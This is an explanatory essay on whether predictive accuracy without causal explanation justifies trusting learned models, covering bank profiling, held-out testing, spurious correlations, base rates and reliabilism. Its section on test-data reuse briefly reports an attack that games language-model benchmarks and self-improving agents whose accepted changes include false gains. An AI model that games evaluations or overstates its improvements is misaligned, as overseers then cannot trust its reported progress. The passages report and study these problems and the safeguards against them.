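# Whether reliable prediction without causal explanation is enough to trust a learned model

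## Two ways to build a profile and the claim that correlation is enough

In information science, profiling means searching records for patterns and using those patterns to identify or represent people. Banks profile customers to find fraud and decide who gets credit, insurers do it to set premiums, and shops do it to decide who gets which offer. A computer can search for patterns that nobody proposed beforehand, and it may find one that predicts behaviour well even though nobody can explain why it holds. Some writers think reliable prediction is enough to justify using such a pattern. Others first want a causal explanation, or at least an account of how the computer arrived at its answer. The dispute took shape in the 2000s over customer databases. It now also concerns the far larger models that engineers build with machine learning, which fits a program to examples instead of requiring someone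 to write out its rules.

Much of the early vocabulary of profiling comes from FIDIS (Future of Identity in the Information Society), an EU-funded network of 24 research institutes. In *D7.2*, the network's 2005 inventory of profiling practices, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt defined a profile as a collection of correlated data that identifies and represents a subject. The subject may be one person or a group, such as people with a raised risk of breast cancer, and the members of a group need not know each other or know that anyone has grouped them. Hildebrandt also separated constructing a profile from applying it to someone. She noted that a profile is used to assess risks and opportunities for whoever uses the data, whose interests may well differ from those of the person described.

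### From bank records to a suspicion

Money laundering is a good case for following the whole process, because banks have to look for it and seldom find out whether they were right. In *Fighting money laundering with technology*, Demetis (2019) followed one British retail bank, "Bank X", for about two and a half years as it tried to spot customers who were using their accounts to make criminal earnings look legitimate. The bank's work closely matches the steps in FIDIS's *D7.2*, which run from collecting data to acting on the result.

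The bank collects records of almost half a billion transactions a quarter, in 99 categories such as cash deposits and cash-machine withdrawals. Problems can start at this stage, because a profile can include only what someone has recorded as data. FIDIS stresses that recording translates events into data, and that the translation may be poor from the start or may stop fitting the facts later. Bank X's databases contained gaps and mistaken manual entries, and banks in general cannot see what their customers do at other banks.

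Preparing the data means linking separate transactions to the same client, since suspicion usually depends on a client's behavior over time, not on a single payment. The next step is mining, in which an analyst or a program either looks for new patterns or checks whether an existing profile fits. The simplest kind of pattern is that one thing occurs in, say, 93% of the cases in which another occurs. Bank X began with existing profiles. Its software vendor supplied about 100 rules describing how launderers behave, and the bank switched on seven or eight of them. Every night the software checked the previous three months of transactions against the active rules.

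Later the bank instead started with accounts that branch staff with a good record of spotting launderers had already reported, and checked which categories the transactions fell into. Only 14 of the 99 categories turned out to matter, although the department had expected laundering to spread across many. Cash made up about 60% of the activity.

A person still has to interpret what the software flags. FIDIS's *D2.2*, a collection of use cases, gives the example of a butcher whose account shows a sudden peak, which may come from crime or from the sale of a house. At Bank X, around ten analysts did this work and passed the cases they found credible to a reporting officer, the only person in the bank who could file a formal report with the national authorities. Backhouse and Canhoto (2007) point out in *Profiling under conditions of ambiguity* that deciding to report is a decision under ambiguity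 whenever the profile behind it lacks universal empirical support.

Finally, the results are used to update the profile. Bank X repeatedly changed its method in response to one number, the share of software alerts that its analysts judged suspicious after checking them.

| What Bank X had done | Share of alerts that analysts upheld |
|---|---|
| Switched on seven or eight of the vendor's rules | under 0.1% |
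| Adjusted the rules by trial and error for two years | 1.42% |
| Concentrated on 14 transaction categories | about 5–7% |
| Added demographic data from the marketing department | 17.3% |
| Added a risk score for every customer | 20–22% |

This is a large improvement in the bank's own terms. Checking false alarms had been costing it around £450,000 a year and had demoralised the analysts. Demetis follows the banks in calling the figure a true positive rate, but statisticians use that term for the share of actual launderers a system catches. Bank X's figure is closer to what they call precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and even that assumes the analysts judged the alerts correctly. The bank could hardly check this because the authorities gave it so little feedback. The last rise is the most doubtful because analysts could see a customer's risk score while they judged the alert,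 so some of the gain may come from analysts agreeing with the score.

The score came from ten years of the bank's past reports. Men appeared in them more often than women, so on a scale from 0 to 5, being male had a weight of 1.52 and being female 0.62. Living in certain postcodes had a weight of 3.48. The bank also found by accident that customers with a high laundering risk tended to belong to a marketing group that was more likely than others to apply for a loan. It used that comparison to pick out high-risk postcodes, some of which later matched those of suspects whom police arrested after the London bombings of July 2005. Nobody can tell whether the match is significant without knowing how many postcodes the bank picked out, because a long enough list would include a few suspects' postcodes by chance.

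### Top-down and bottom-up search

Each of the vendor's rules started from a person's assumption about how launderers behave, and the software looked for customers who behaved that way. FIDIS calls this top-down analysis and likens it to traditional social science, in which a researcher starts with a hypothesis and tests it on a sample. The approach runs into trouble when the data contain so many variables that nobody can easily think of a good hypothesis, let alone be sure that no better one exists. The link with loans came from bottom-up analysis, in which a program searches the data for patterns that nobody proposed, and any hypothesis comes afterwards.

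FIDIS then divides bottom-up analysis by how much guidance the program gets. In a directed search, an expert in the field suggests which data are likely to be informative, so the search starts with at least a hunch about possible correlations. An undirected search has no such advice. In practice, most data mining is directed to some degree, because unguided searches turn up too many spurious correlations. Bank X's laundering and marketing staff, for example, held several workshops to decide which demographic data to use. Completely undirected searches are probably rarer than the debate about them suggests.

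Even so, easier searching changed where an investigation could start. In the nineteenth century, the criminologist Cesare Lombroso examined prisoners' skulls and the statistician Adolphe Quetelet looked at their social backgrounds, each because he believed he would find the cause of crime there. FIDIS's *D7.4*, a companion report on profiling and democracy, contrasts them with the data miner, who finds the correlation itself informative and draws questions from it. The contrast seems historically accurate, but it doesn't show that the older approach was better, since Lombroso's causal hypothesis was worthless.

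Writers on profiling often call top-down analysis "supervised" and bottom-up analysis "unsupervised". In machine learning, these terms describe whether the training examples come with the right answer, called a label, and not whether someone proposed a pattern beforehand. Supervised learning uses labeled examples, while unsupervised learning uses unlabeled ones, for instance to group similar accounts into clusters.

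Suppose Bank X trained a neural network, a program with many adjustable numerical weights, on ten years of alerts, each marked as upheld or dismissed. This would be supervised learning, because every example is labelled, and also a bottom-up search, because nobody told the program what distinguishes upheld alerts from dismissed ones. *Profiling the European Citizen* (Hildebrandt and Gutwirth, 2008), the book that grew out of the FIDIS work, separates these two distinctions in its chapter on algorithms, which covers testing a structure versus exploring for one under one heading and supervised versus unsupervised methods under another.

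The confusion matters because a reader who equates "supervised" with "top-down" will assume that a supervised model has a hypothesis behind it, and will give the model whatever credibility that hypothesis had. Usually there is no hypothesis. Credit models, image classifiers and most other systems that predict a known outcome are both supervised and bottom-up, and they are the main subject of the argument over prediction without explanation. The labels are also less reassuring than the word "supervised" implies. In the bank's case, they would record what analysts thought, and the analysts could be wrong about whether a customer was a launderer.

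### Knowledge without causes or reasons

In *The Power of Knowledge*, a dissertation on data mining and group profiling in epidemiology, the Dutch legal scholar Bart Custers (2004) counts a pattern found in this way as knowledge, even if the person who found it cannot explain it. On the definition that FIDIS quotes from Custers, a pattern becomes knowledge when it is interesting and certain enough for a user, by the user's own criteria. It is interesting if it is new to the user, useful for the user's goal and not trivial to compute. Its certainty depends on factors such as data integrity and sample size.

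A profile does not require a causal link. Custers (2018), in *Data Mining and Profiling in Big Data*, an encyclopedia entry that repeats the definition, gives an invented example in which drivers of red cars might get lung cancer more often than drivers of blue ones. This would be a perfectly good group profile even if car colour had no effect on lung cancer. The entry also gives the field's standard definition of knowledge discovery, which requires patterns to be valid, new, potentially useful and "ultimately understandable". But when Custers goes on to describe what makes a pattern interesting, the description includes novelty and usefulness and omits understandability.

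By this standard, Bank X's link between laundering and loans was knowledge, because the bank had not known it, could use it, and could not have found it by glancing at a ledger. It was up to the bank to decide whether the link was certain enough. The definition gives no say to the customers in the marketing group, and this omission bears on the subject of the dissertation. Custers set out to analyse the moral problems that arise when insurers, employers and lenders judge people as members of groups, such as residents of a postcode or consumers of peanut butter.

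Hildebrandt (2006), in *Profiling*, drew a sharper contrast with traditional science, which starts from hypotheses and tests them to find causes or reasons. Profiling yields a "pragmatic type of knowledge that predicts future behaviour on statistical grounds", often from data that look trivial individually. Hildebrandt's examples include genetic profiling, which can link a gene to a disease when the causal chain between them is almost wholly unknown, and typing rhythm, which can identify a person across visits to a website.

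Hildebrandt does not recommend this, and in the same article she insists that profiling needs professional judgement to discard irrelevant correlations. If a search connected a certain way of walking with a learning disability, specialists in learning disabilities would have to assess whether the connection was relevant. Because decisions that affect people's lives are based on such inferences, she wants citizens to have legal and technical means to anticipate and contest the profiles that others may apply to them. The title of her chapter on profiling in the 2008 book is also phrased as a question, "A New Type of Knowledge?"

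In *The End of Theory*, Chris Anderson (2008), a journalist and the editor in chief of *Wired*, announced that very large collections of data had made the scientific method obsolete. He argues roughly as follows. Scientists look for a mechanism that connects two things because a correlation alone might be a coincidence, but their models of such mechanisms are always wrong to some degree. Newton's physics failed at the scale of the atom, and the simple genetics of dominant and recessive genes has turned out to be a caricature. With enough data, "correlation is enough," and it is better to let statistical algorithms find the patterns than to keep looking for models.

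Anderson's two main examples support only the modest claim that someone can get useful results in a particular case without a theory of that case. Hildebrandt had described roughly this two years earlier, and Anderson added that there was no reason to want more. His first example was Google, which he said ranks web pages by the statistics of incoming links without knowing why one page is better than another. That is true of the individual pages, but the method came from the hypothesis that a link to a page is a kind of recommendation of it, which is closer to what FIDIS calls top-down analysis than to bottom-up. His second example was the biologist Craig Venter, who sequenced genetic material from sea water and air and found thousands of new species while knowing almost nothing about them beyond a stretch of sequence. But an unfamiliar sequence is evidence of a new species only to someone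 who already accepts a good deal of theory about genes, heredity and common descent.

Critics replied within days. Princeton CITP's *The End of Theory*, a blog post of 26 June 2008 from the Center for Information Technology Policy, conceded that more data can rule out coincidence but argued that coincidence had never been the main problem. Suppose people who eat spinach have stronger muscles. Spinach may build muscle, or people in poor health, who have weak muscles, may dislike spinach, perhaps because it harms them. If it does harm them, telling everyone to eat more would do damage. An illness might also cause both the weakness and the dislike. The correlation is the same in each case, however many people are in the database, but the right advice differs. One reader commented that analysts usually weed out such correlations by gathering more data and controlling for other variables. Another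 replied that observational data alone, in any quantity, can't exclude an unknown common cause, and that someone has to change one thing and see whether the other changes.

The spinach argument decisively shows that correlation is not enough to decide what people should eat, contrary to Anderson's claim. But much of his claim still holds. For example, a shop that only wants to know which customers will buy dumbbells can use their spinach purchases as a clue, whichever causal explanation is true.

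### Two aims in statistics

Statisticians had already been arguing about this split, and more carefully. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, described two cultures among them. Both start from a natural process that turns inputs into an outcome. Statisticians in the first culture assume a form for that process, such as a straight-line relation plus random noise, estimate the numbers in the formula from data, and draw conclusions about nature from the estimates. Those in the second treat the process as unknown, look for any algorithm that predicts the outcome from the inputs, and judge the algorithm by its accuracy on new cases. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture and thought it had harmed the field. When an assumed model fits badly, the conclusions describe the model's mechanism rather than nature's. His case for prediction differed from the one *Wired* would later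 print, because he still wanted to learn about the process and held that a model that predicts poorly is an unreliable source of information about it.

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, showed why the two aims can call for different models even when the data are the same. Let $f(x)$ be the true average outcome for cases with characteristics $x$, and $\hat{f}(x)$ the prediction of a model that someone has fitted to a sample. The expected squared error on a new case then splits into three parts:

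$$E\left[(Y - \hat{f}(x))^2\right] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + \left(E[\hat{f}(x)] - f(x)\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat{f}(x))$$

The first part of prediction error is noise in the outcome itself, which no model can remove. The second is bias, the error that comes from giving the model the wrong form. The third is variance, how much the predictions would shift if the modeller had drawn a different sample. A modeller who wants to explain the outcome tries to reduce bias to get the structure right, while one who wants to predict it cares only about the total error and will accept some bias in exchange for a larger drop in variance.

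A model known to be wrong can therefore predict better than the correct one. Leaving out a variable that affects the outcome may improve predictions when the data are noisy, the sample is small, the variable's effect is weak, or it overlaps heavily with variables already in the model. Good predictions do not show that a model has the causes right, since a model that has them wrong can still predict well. This gives Anderson less support than it may seem to, because his essay was about a world with too much data. Variance shrinks as samples grow, so a deliberately wrong model has the greatest advantage when data are scarce.

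### What is missing, and what trust would mean

People who complain that nobody can explain a model's prediction may mean that nobody knows why the pattern holds in the world, or that nobody can follow how the model gets from its input to its output. The second problem is usually called opacity. People confuse the two, no doubt because they often occur together, but each can occur alone.

Bank X's risk model is fully transparent, but it provides no explanation for the pattern it uses. Anyone with a list of the weights could work out a customer's score by hand and see what each item contributed. The bank still wouldn't know why people in one postcode should launder more money than people in another, or whether they do launder more rather than just get reported more often. Many simple credit scores have the same limitation. If a lender gives points for years at the same address, an applicant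 can check all the arithmetic without learning whether staying at one address makes people repay or a steady income leads to both.

The reverse case comes from physics, where engineers sometimes train a neural network to imitate a slow simulation of, say, air flowing over a wing. Nobody can work out the physics from the network's weights, but the equations behind the simulation are well understood and give about as good an explanation of the pattern as science offers. An engineer who doubts one of the network's answers can run the full simulation and compare.

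Not knowing how a model works and not knowing what causes the outcome it predicts are different problems, and they need different remedies. Inspecting a model can show which inputs drive its output, but not why those inputs are correlated with the outcome. An experiment may establish what causes the outcome without showing whether the model uses that cause. Anderson's essay was about causes in the world, while much of the later argument over neural networks is about opacity. Published replies to one complaint are often presented as if they answered the other.

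"Trust" is also ambiguous. It can mean believing a model's output, acting on it, or imposing a decision on somebody because of it. Bank X shows that these are different attitudes, not degrees of the same one. At best, analysts upheld 20–22% of the alerts the bank's software raised. An analyst who believed that every flagged customer was a suspect would have been wrong about four times in five, by the analysts' own later judgement. Yet it was reasonable to act on the alerts by opening the files, since reading a file takes little effort and the earlier rules had produced fewer than one good case in a thousand. The analyst could sensibly believe only that a flagged customer was more worth checking than the average one.

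Reporting a customer to the authorities is different because the consequences fall on someone who had no part in the choice. Here, too, people acted on the software's results without believing them. One reporting officer told Demetis that the officer's bank passed on almost every case the software produced and let the authorities worry about it. According to FIDIS, failing to disclose a suspicion has been punishable by prison in Britain since 2002, so banks have good reason to report too much. The number of reports made each year in Britain, initially about 20,000, rose by almost 150,000 within a decade.

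Anderson's slogan leaves open which kind of trust correlation is enough for. In his favourite cases, a mistake does almost no harm, such as when a search engine puts the wrong page first or an advertisement reaches someone who ignores it. A mistake can do much more harm when a bank reports a customer because of their postcode and marketing category, even if the correlation is just as strong.

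## What testing on held-back data shows about a mined pattern

Before using a mined pattern, people need to know whether it predicts as well as it seems to. They have no theory of why it should, so the evidence has to come from cases that weren't used to find it. Analysts usually set aside part of the records first, let the program learn from the rest, and then compare its predictions with the known outcomes in the held-back part. Good results on the training records would show very little, because a program that memorised every customer in them would make no mistakes there but be useless on a new customer.

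### What one test can establish

Suppose a model gets 8% of 10,000 held-back cases wrong. Its true error rate, meaning the share it would get wrong over all the cases the same source could supply, is probably a little different, because 10,000 cases are only a sample. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits how different it is likely to be. For $n$ held-back cases and any margin $\varepsilon$,

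$$P(|\text{measured error} - \text{true error}| > \varepsilon) \le 2\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2)$$

An analyst who wants 95% confidence sets the right-hand side to 0.05 and solves for the margin, which gives $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln 40 / 2n}$. For 10,000 cases this is about 1.4 percentage points, so the true error rate should lie between 6.6% and 9.4%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

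The formula does not depend on how the model works or why the pattern holds. A pattern that a computer happened to find gets the same guarantee as one that a criminologist derived from a theory of crime. This is the main reason, and a good one, for calling a mined pattern reliable.

The guarantee holds only if the analyst fixed the model before looking at the held-back cases, and if those cases are independent draws from the same source as the cases the model will be used on. If customers behave differently next year, the margin no longer applies. Independence is easy to get wrong even when their behaviour stays the same. Suppose Bank X held back 10,000 transactions by 200 customers but left other transactions by the same people in the training data. A model could do well on the test just by recognising the customers. Even if the bank held back all of those customers' transactions, it would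 have closer to 200 independent cases than 10,000, and the margin for 200 is almost ±10 points.

Choosing among many models widens the margin of error surprisingly little, provided the analyst fixed all of them in advance. With $T$ models, the chance that at least one measured error is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $T$ times the bound for a single model. The margin therefore grows only with the square root of the logarithm of $T$. Going from one model to a million widens it from ±1.4 points to about ±3.0.

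### What a search finds in noise

A search with no held-back data is much more dangerous. Suppose a bank has 10,000 attributes for each customer, none related to fraud, and an analyst tests each for a link with fraud at p = 0.01. Each attribute has a 1% chance of passing, so the analyst should expect about 100 "findings", all of them false. If the analyst tests these 100 again on a fresh sample, about one will pass.

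Most real links pass both the first test and the retest on held-back data. Suppose 20 more attributes really are related to fraud, and each test detects a real link four times in five. The first test then yields about 116 findings, 16 of them real. The retest leaves about 14, 13 of them real. The analyst could instead have made the first test stricter by dividing the threshold by the number of attributes, but a threshold of one in a million would also reject many real but weak links.

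Nobody can tell how strong the evidence for a mined pattern is without knowing how many other patterns the program tried. The data scientist Clare Ann Gollnick makes the general point in *Being Profiled* (2018), a collection edited by Bayamlıoğlu, Baraliuc and colleagues, with the example of a coin that lands tails eight times in a row. If someone tossed it ten times in all, the run is good evidence that the coin is biased, since a fair coin produces such a run in fewer than 1% of ten-toss experiments. But a fair coin tossed 10,000 times will produce about 20 such runs, so the strength of the evidence depends on the number of tosses.

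Gollnick thinks this is what went wrong in biology and psychology, where scientists run many experiments and publish the ones that work. At the usual threshold of p = 0.05, a false positive becomes more likely than not once there are 14 independent experiments, though she puts the number at around twenty. When drug companies tried to reproduce published findings, Bayer succeeded with under 30% of them and Amgen with about 11%. Training a model also means trying many candidates and keeping the best, so Gollnick expected machine learning to have a similar crisis. She expected held-back data to be the main protection, and developers to weaken it by testing on it repeatedly.

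### Using the same test data again

Developers usually make held-back data a less reliable test by reusing it. They test a model, look at the score, change the model and test again on the same cases. The later models then depend on the held-back data, so the bound for a million models fixed in advance doesn't cover them.

A worthless model can score well on held-back data if its builder can see how earlier guesses scored. Suppose someone tosses coins to make 1,000 lists of guesses about 10,000 held-back customers, half of whom defaulted. They check each list's score, reverse every list that scores below 50%, and then let the 1,000 lists vote on each customer. The vote will be right about 60% of the time on these customers and 50% of the time on any others. If they had fixed 1,000 models beforehand, the margin of error would have been under ±2.5 points. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set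 Overuse* (2019) reports that with $k$ models and $n$ held-back cases, the error grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log k / n}$ if nobody looks at the scores between tests, and can grow as fast as $\sqrt{k/n}$ if somebody does.

One remedy is to limit what the developer learns from each test. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) put an algorithm between the developer and the held-back data. The algorithm reports how well a model performs but reveals very little about individual cases. They proved that a developer can test many models this way, choosing each based on earlier results, without accidentally fitting the held-back data.

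Most developers never adopted such a method, and the results have been better than the theory would suggest. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, recounts that statisticians wanted test sets locked away, but machine-learning researchers put them on the internet. Researchers competed for nearly a decade on ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures, yet the ranking of their models carries over to other datasets, although the absolute scores do not. If the competitors had mainly been fitting the test pictures, the ranking should have failed to carry over too. So Gollnick's crisis did not come in the form she expected, at least in image recognition. But this gives little assurance to somebody who needs to know that a model is wrong 8% of the time, and not just that it beats its rival.

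The reassuring record may also depend on developers watching a single score. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, attacked four language-model benchmarks with a method similar to the coin-toss vote. When the benchmark released only an overall score, the attacker came first on the test data but not on fresh data in 48% of trials. When it released results for several tasks, this happened in 95% of trials. They do not establish how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

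AI agents now do this kind of tuning by themselves. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, had a small language model propose changes to a program that classifies forest cover, and tested them on the same evaluation data for 200 rounds. Under the worst of the acceptance rules they compared, 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements. Their own rule, which reports only whether a change was accepted and requires stronger evidence as the search goes on, reduced this to zero. The final program was about as good as under the best competing rules, so the main benefit of the stricter rule was more accurate claims of progress.

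### Registering the plan beforehand

Experimental scientists have a more direct remedy. They publish the hypothesis and the planned analysis before they collect any data. In the same collection as Gollnick, Hildebrandt proposes that anyone who puts a machine learning application on the market should similarly have to preregister the research design behind it, including later updates, perhaps under the EU's Machinery Directive. People could then use the registered design to contest the developer's claims about safety and reliability. She is especially worried about what she calls P-hacking, where the capital P stands for the performance measure. If a system scores 67% on one measure and 98% on another, the developer will be tempted to report only the second.

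A 2015 Google blog post about the method of Dwork and colleagues called preregistration "in general too restrictive" for modern data analysis. This objection is right about the search for a model, because developers settle a design by trying things, and a plan that fixed every step would rule out most of machine learning. It is a much weaker objection to registering the final test. Developers can search however they like and still commit beforehand to the test data, the measure and the number of attempts, which would deal with both P-hacking and repeated testing. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies a rule of this kind to AI agents that modify themselves. Its guarantee holds only if the system freezes each candidate before collecting a fresh sample to test it.

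### Patterns that have to be there

Calude and Longo (2016), in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, replied to Anderson by arguing mathematically that large databases must contain regularities, whatever the data describe, and that most of these regularities are meaningless.

Any string of nine zeros and ones contains at least three equal digits that are evenly spaced, for instance in positions 1, 5 and 9. Eight digits aren't enough, as 01100110 shows. Van der Waerden's theorem extends this to evenly spaced sequences of any length and to any number of different symbols, as long as the string is long enough. Ramsey's theorem extends the idea to relations. In its best-known case, any party of six people includes three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. Both theorems hold even for data generated by coin tosses, so a data miner who finds a regularity of this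 sort has learnt only that the database is large.

The mathematics is sound, but it guarantees only that some regularity will appear somewhere, and gives no reason to expect the same one in new data. If a miner finds that digits 1, 5 and 9 match in one random binary string, there is a three in four chance that the digits in those positions won't all match in another. With 20 positions, the chance that they all match is about one in half a million. The new string has its own regularities, but they are in other places, so they don't make the tested pattern more likely to hold. Testing a pattern on fresh data therefore answers this part of the argument almost completely.

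The forced patterns are also small. *The Biological Consequences of the Computational World* (2017), which restates the argument informally, acknowledges that the database would have to be "huge". Paul Erdős showed in 1947 that a group of a million people need not include 40 who all know each other or 40 who are all strangers. Ramsey's theorem therefore does not explain why a bank would find thousands of customers who all resemble one another.

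Pawliuk and Waddell (2017) made the argument usable for analysts in *Using Ramsey theory to measure unavoidable spurious correlations in Big Data*. However an analyst labels the pairs in a large group as alike or unlike, at least about a quarter of all trios will be uniform, with all three pairs alike or all three unlike. Labelling each pair by coin toss also gives a quarter on average, so in this case an ordinary comparison with chance already accounts for the unavoidable regularities.

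Calude and Longo's further claim, that most correlations are spurious, depends on a different step. They call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database, and they show that nearly all possible strings of data are random in the sense that no program can compress them much. But real databases are not drawn at random from all possible strings. Calude and Longo calculate that a random string of 2,048 bits has a chance of less than $10^{-82}$ of being compressible by 13.6%, the figure they give for the average saving from good compression software. If ordinary files shrink by that much on average, they are not typical strings.

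They also argue that no one can predict a complex system by analogy with the past, because it takes far too long to return to an earlier state. If 100 numbered balls start in one of two urns and one ball changes urns every second, all 100 take around $2^{100}$ seconds on average to return to the first urn. But a bank needs only the few customer attributes in its model to recur, and they recur constantly among half a billion transactions a quarter.

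Testing on held-back data is less informative when a pattern appears in both samples for an uninteresting reason. Two quantities that rise steadily for 20 years will correlate strongly, and if the analyst holds back every fourth year, those years will show the correlation too. Hamzi, Clausel and colleagues (2026), in *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity*, give the example of Neptune's distance from the Sun and burglary rates. In their simulations, chance correlations were far more common between smooth, simple series than between irregular ones. Years from the middle of a trend are not independent cases, so a better test uses a later period in which the two trends could have diverged.

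### Groups with no right answer

Every test so far has compared a prediction with a known outcome, which unsupervised methods don't have. In k-means clustering, the analyst chooses a number of groups, k, and the program places k centres among the data. It assigns each case to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its cases, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. The program will return k groups from any data, including noise.

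K-means can produce convincing groups even when the data has no natural clusters. If it divides numbers spread evenly at random between 0 and 1 into two groups, it will cut them near the middle, and the variance within the groups will be 75% lower than the variance of the whole. With five groups the reduction is 96%, and a marketing department could easily believe it had found five kinds of customer. A fresh sample won't reveal the mistake, because k-means will make nearly the same cuts again.

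Testing whether a cluster is reliable requires an outcome that was not used to form it. An insurer might cluster its customers in January and check a year later who has renewed. If 58% of a cluster of 400 renewed, against 50% of customers overall, the 8-point difference exceeds the margin of ±6.8 points given by Hoeffding's inequality. If the insurer picked this cluster from 50 of the same size because its renewal rate was so high, the margin widens to ±9.7 points and the difference may be luck. A shop that uses clusters only to arrange its catalogue does not need this test, because it is making no prediction that could turn out wrong, though some groupings may be handier than others.

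### When the target is rare

A model can pass a held-back test with excellent marks and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose that 10 of a million travellers are people the police are looking for. A screening model has 99% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 99% of the real targets, and 99% specificity, meaning that it clears 99% of everyone else. It will flag about 10 targets and about 10,000 other people. The chance that a flagged traveller is a target is

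$$\frac{0.99 \times 10}{0.99 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 999{,}990} \approx 0.001$$

or about one in a thousand. For half the alarms to be right, the specificity would have to be about 99.999%. Overall accuracy is no guide here, since a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.999% of travellers.

A flagged traveller is still about a hundred times as likely as the average traveller to be a target. Whether the alarms are worth using depends on what happens to the 10,000 people flagged by mistake. At Bank X, similarly, opening a file on a customer was less serious than reporting them. A second test of the same quality would cut the false alarms to about 100, but only if its errors were independent of the first test's, and two models that use the same records will often make the same mistakes. Setting a stricter threshold also reduces false alarms, but it misses more targets.

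Sensitivity is also hard to measure when targets are rare. The police can work out the false alarm rate after a few days at the airport, because nearly everyone the model flags is innocent. But if they have only ten known targets to test the model on and it catches all ten, its true sensitivity could still be as low as about 70%. Once the model is in use, the police never learn about most of the targets it misses.

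### Assumptions without a stated theory

People who mine data without a hypothesis still make choices that, like a hypothesis, limit which patterns they can find. Hildebrandt points out that developers tend to use whatever data are easiest to get, and that they may remove something important when they clean out what they take for noise. Somebody also has to choose the features, the attributes the program can use. Bank X's software used the last three months of transactions, which is sensible only if three months is long enough to reveal laundering.

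The choice of algorithm also brings in assumptions. Hildebrandt describes the "hypotheses space", the set of mathematical functions the program can consider, as something like an informed guess by its developer. If the space contains only straight lines, the program can't find that both very small and very large deposits are risky. In k-means, recording an amount in pence instead of pounds changes which customers count as close to each other, and so changes the groups. A held-back test can reveal some bad choices, since a poor set of functions usually predicts poorly, but it doesn't necessarily show why the predictions are poor. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes a challenge in which hundreds of researchers submitted thousands of models to predict how people's lives would turn out six years later, and even the winner barely beat a simple baseline. The sample may have been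 too small, the study may have been badly designed, or such outcomes may be unpredictable.

Wrong labels are worse, because a held-back test can't reveal them. The held-back labels come from the same source as the training labels, so they contain the same kinds of mistakes. Suppose Bank X's analysts misjudge 20% of alerts, and a model agrees with them on 95% of held-back cases. The bank would record an accuracy of 95%, while the model's true accuracy would be between 75% and 85%. Testing on more held-back alerts would only make the 95% estimate more precise. To find the mistakes, the bank would have to learn from another source, such as the courts, which customers were really laundering money.

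## The case for trusting a model on its record

Suppose a model has passed a well-run test on fresh cases with correct labels, but nobody can say why its pattern holds or follow how it works. Process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, would explain why someone might still be justified in believing the model's next output. On this view, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Sight and memory are reliable in ordinary conditions, while guesswork and wishful thinking are not, and the believer doesn't need to know why. People can't say how they recognise their friends' faces, for example, but they still seem to have good reason to believe that a friend has just walked in.

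Goldman added that a belief is not justified if the believer had another reliable process available that would have led them to give it up. A doctor who accepts a model's diagnosis without looking at an available blood test that rules it out is therefore not justified, however good the model is.

The best-known objection to reliabilism comes from Laurence BonJour, who imagined a man with a reliable power of clairvoyance and no evidence that he has it. If the man suddenly believes that the president is in New York, many people would call the belief irrational even though a reliable process produced it. Trusting a tested model is easier to defend because its users have the kind of evidence the clairvoyant lacked, a record of past performance, though their justification is only as good as that record.

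### Justification by transparency and by reliability

Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) applies Goldman's idea to algorithms under the name computational reliabilism and contrasts it with justification by transparency. On the transparency view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm arrived at it, and the person has reason to believe that account. On Durán's view, a person is justified if and only if a reliable algorithm produced the output. A reliable algorithm gives true outputs most of the time, and its makers must have specified, coded and maintained it using "reliability indicators", such as validation against real data.

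Reliability in this sense is a tendency to give correct results, not a count of past successes. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, explain the difference by how likely the next result is to be correct. If two programs have each calculated 50 chemotherapy doses correctly, one because it is reliable and the other by luck, the reliable program is more likely to get the next dose right.

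"True most of the time" is too loose a definition of reliability when the outcome is rare. The model that screened travellers for the police would meet it, even though nearly all its alarms were false. The definition makes sense only when applied separately to each kind of output. A model can then be reliable when it clears people but unreliable when it flags them.

Durán and Jongsma's main argument against relying on transparency is that it leads to a regress. If a second program explains the first, the user needs a reason to believe the second, which may be just as hard to follow. This is a good argument against explanations from another opaque program, but not against a model that people can follow directly, such as Bank X's risk score. Durán and Jongsma would still count transparency as one more indicator of reliability, and at one point they call it necessary, which is hard to reconcile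 with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require it.

### The argument from medicine

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone found out how it relieves pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for even longer without being sure why it works. In 2019 the ethicist Alex John London used such cases to argue against a general requirement that medical AI be explainable. Medical theories are much less complete than the theories of loads and materials that let structural engineers explain why a bridge will stand. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical development never win approval, even though researchers usually had a theory of why each drug should work. London argues that when theories are this weak, a careful test of whether something works is better evidence than an explanation of why it should.

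Some of these theories also did harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, believing this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A in the hope of preventing it. More of them got cancer, and more died, than in the comparison group.

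London adds that doctors' own judgement is often opaque. When they adjust a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses, they often go beyond the published evidence and cannot fully explain their decisions. Researchers can at least test a model on thousands of cases. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because it is easier to understand, some patients will be misdiagnosed unnecessarily. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* defends interpretability against the charge that it is a "lethal prejudice", partly by arguing that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. This is a fair practical point, since a model that doctors ignore helps nobody, but it does not show that doctors would be right to ignore it.

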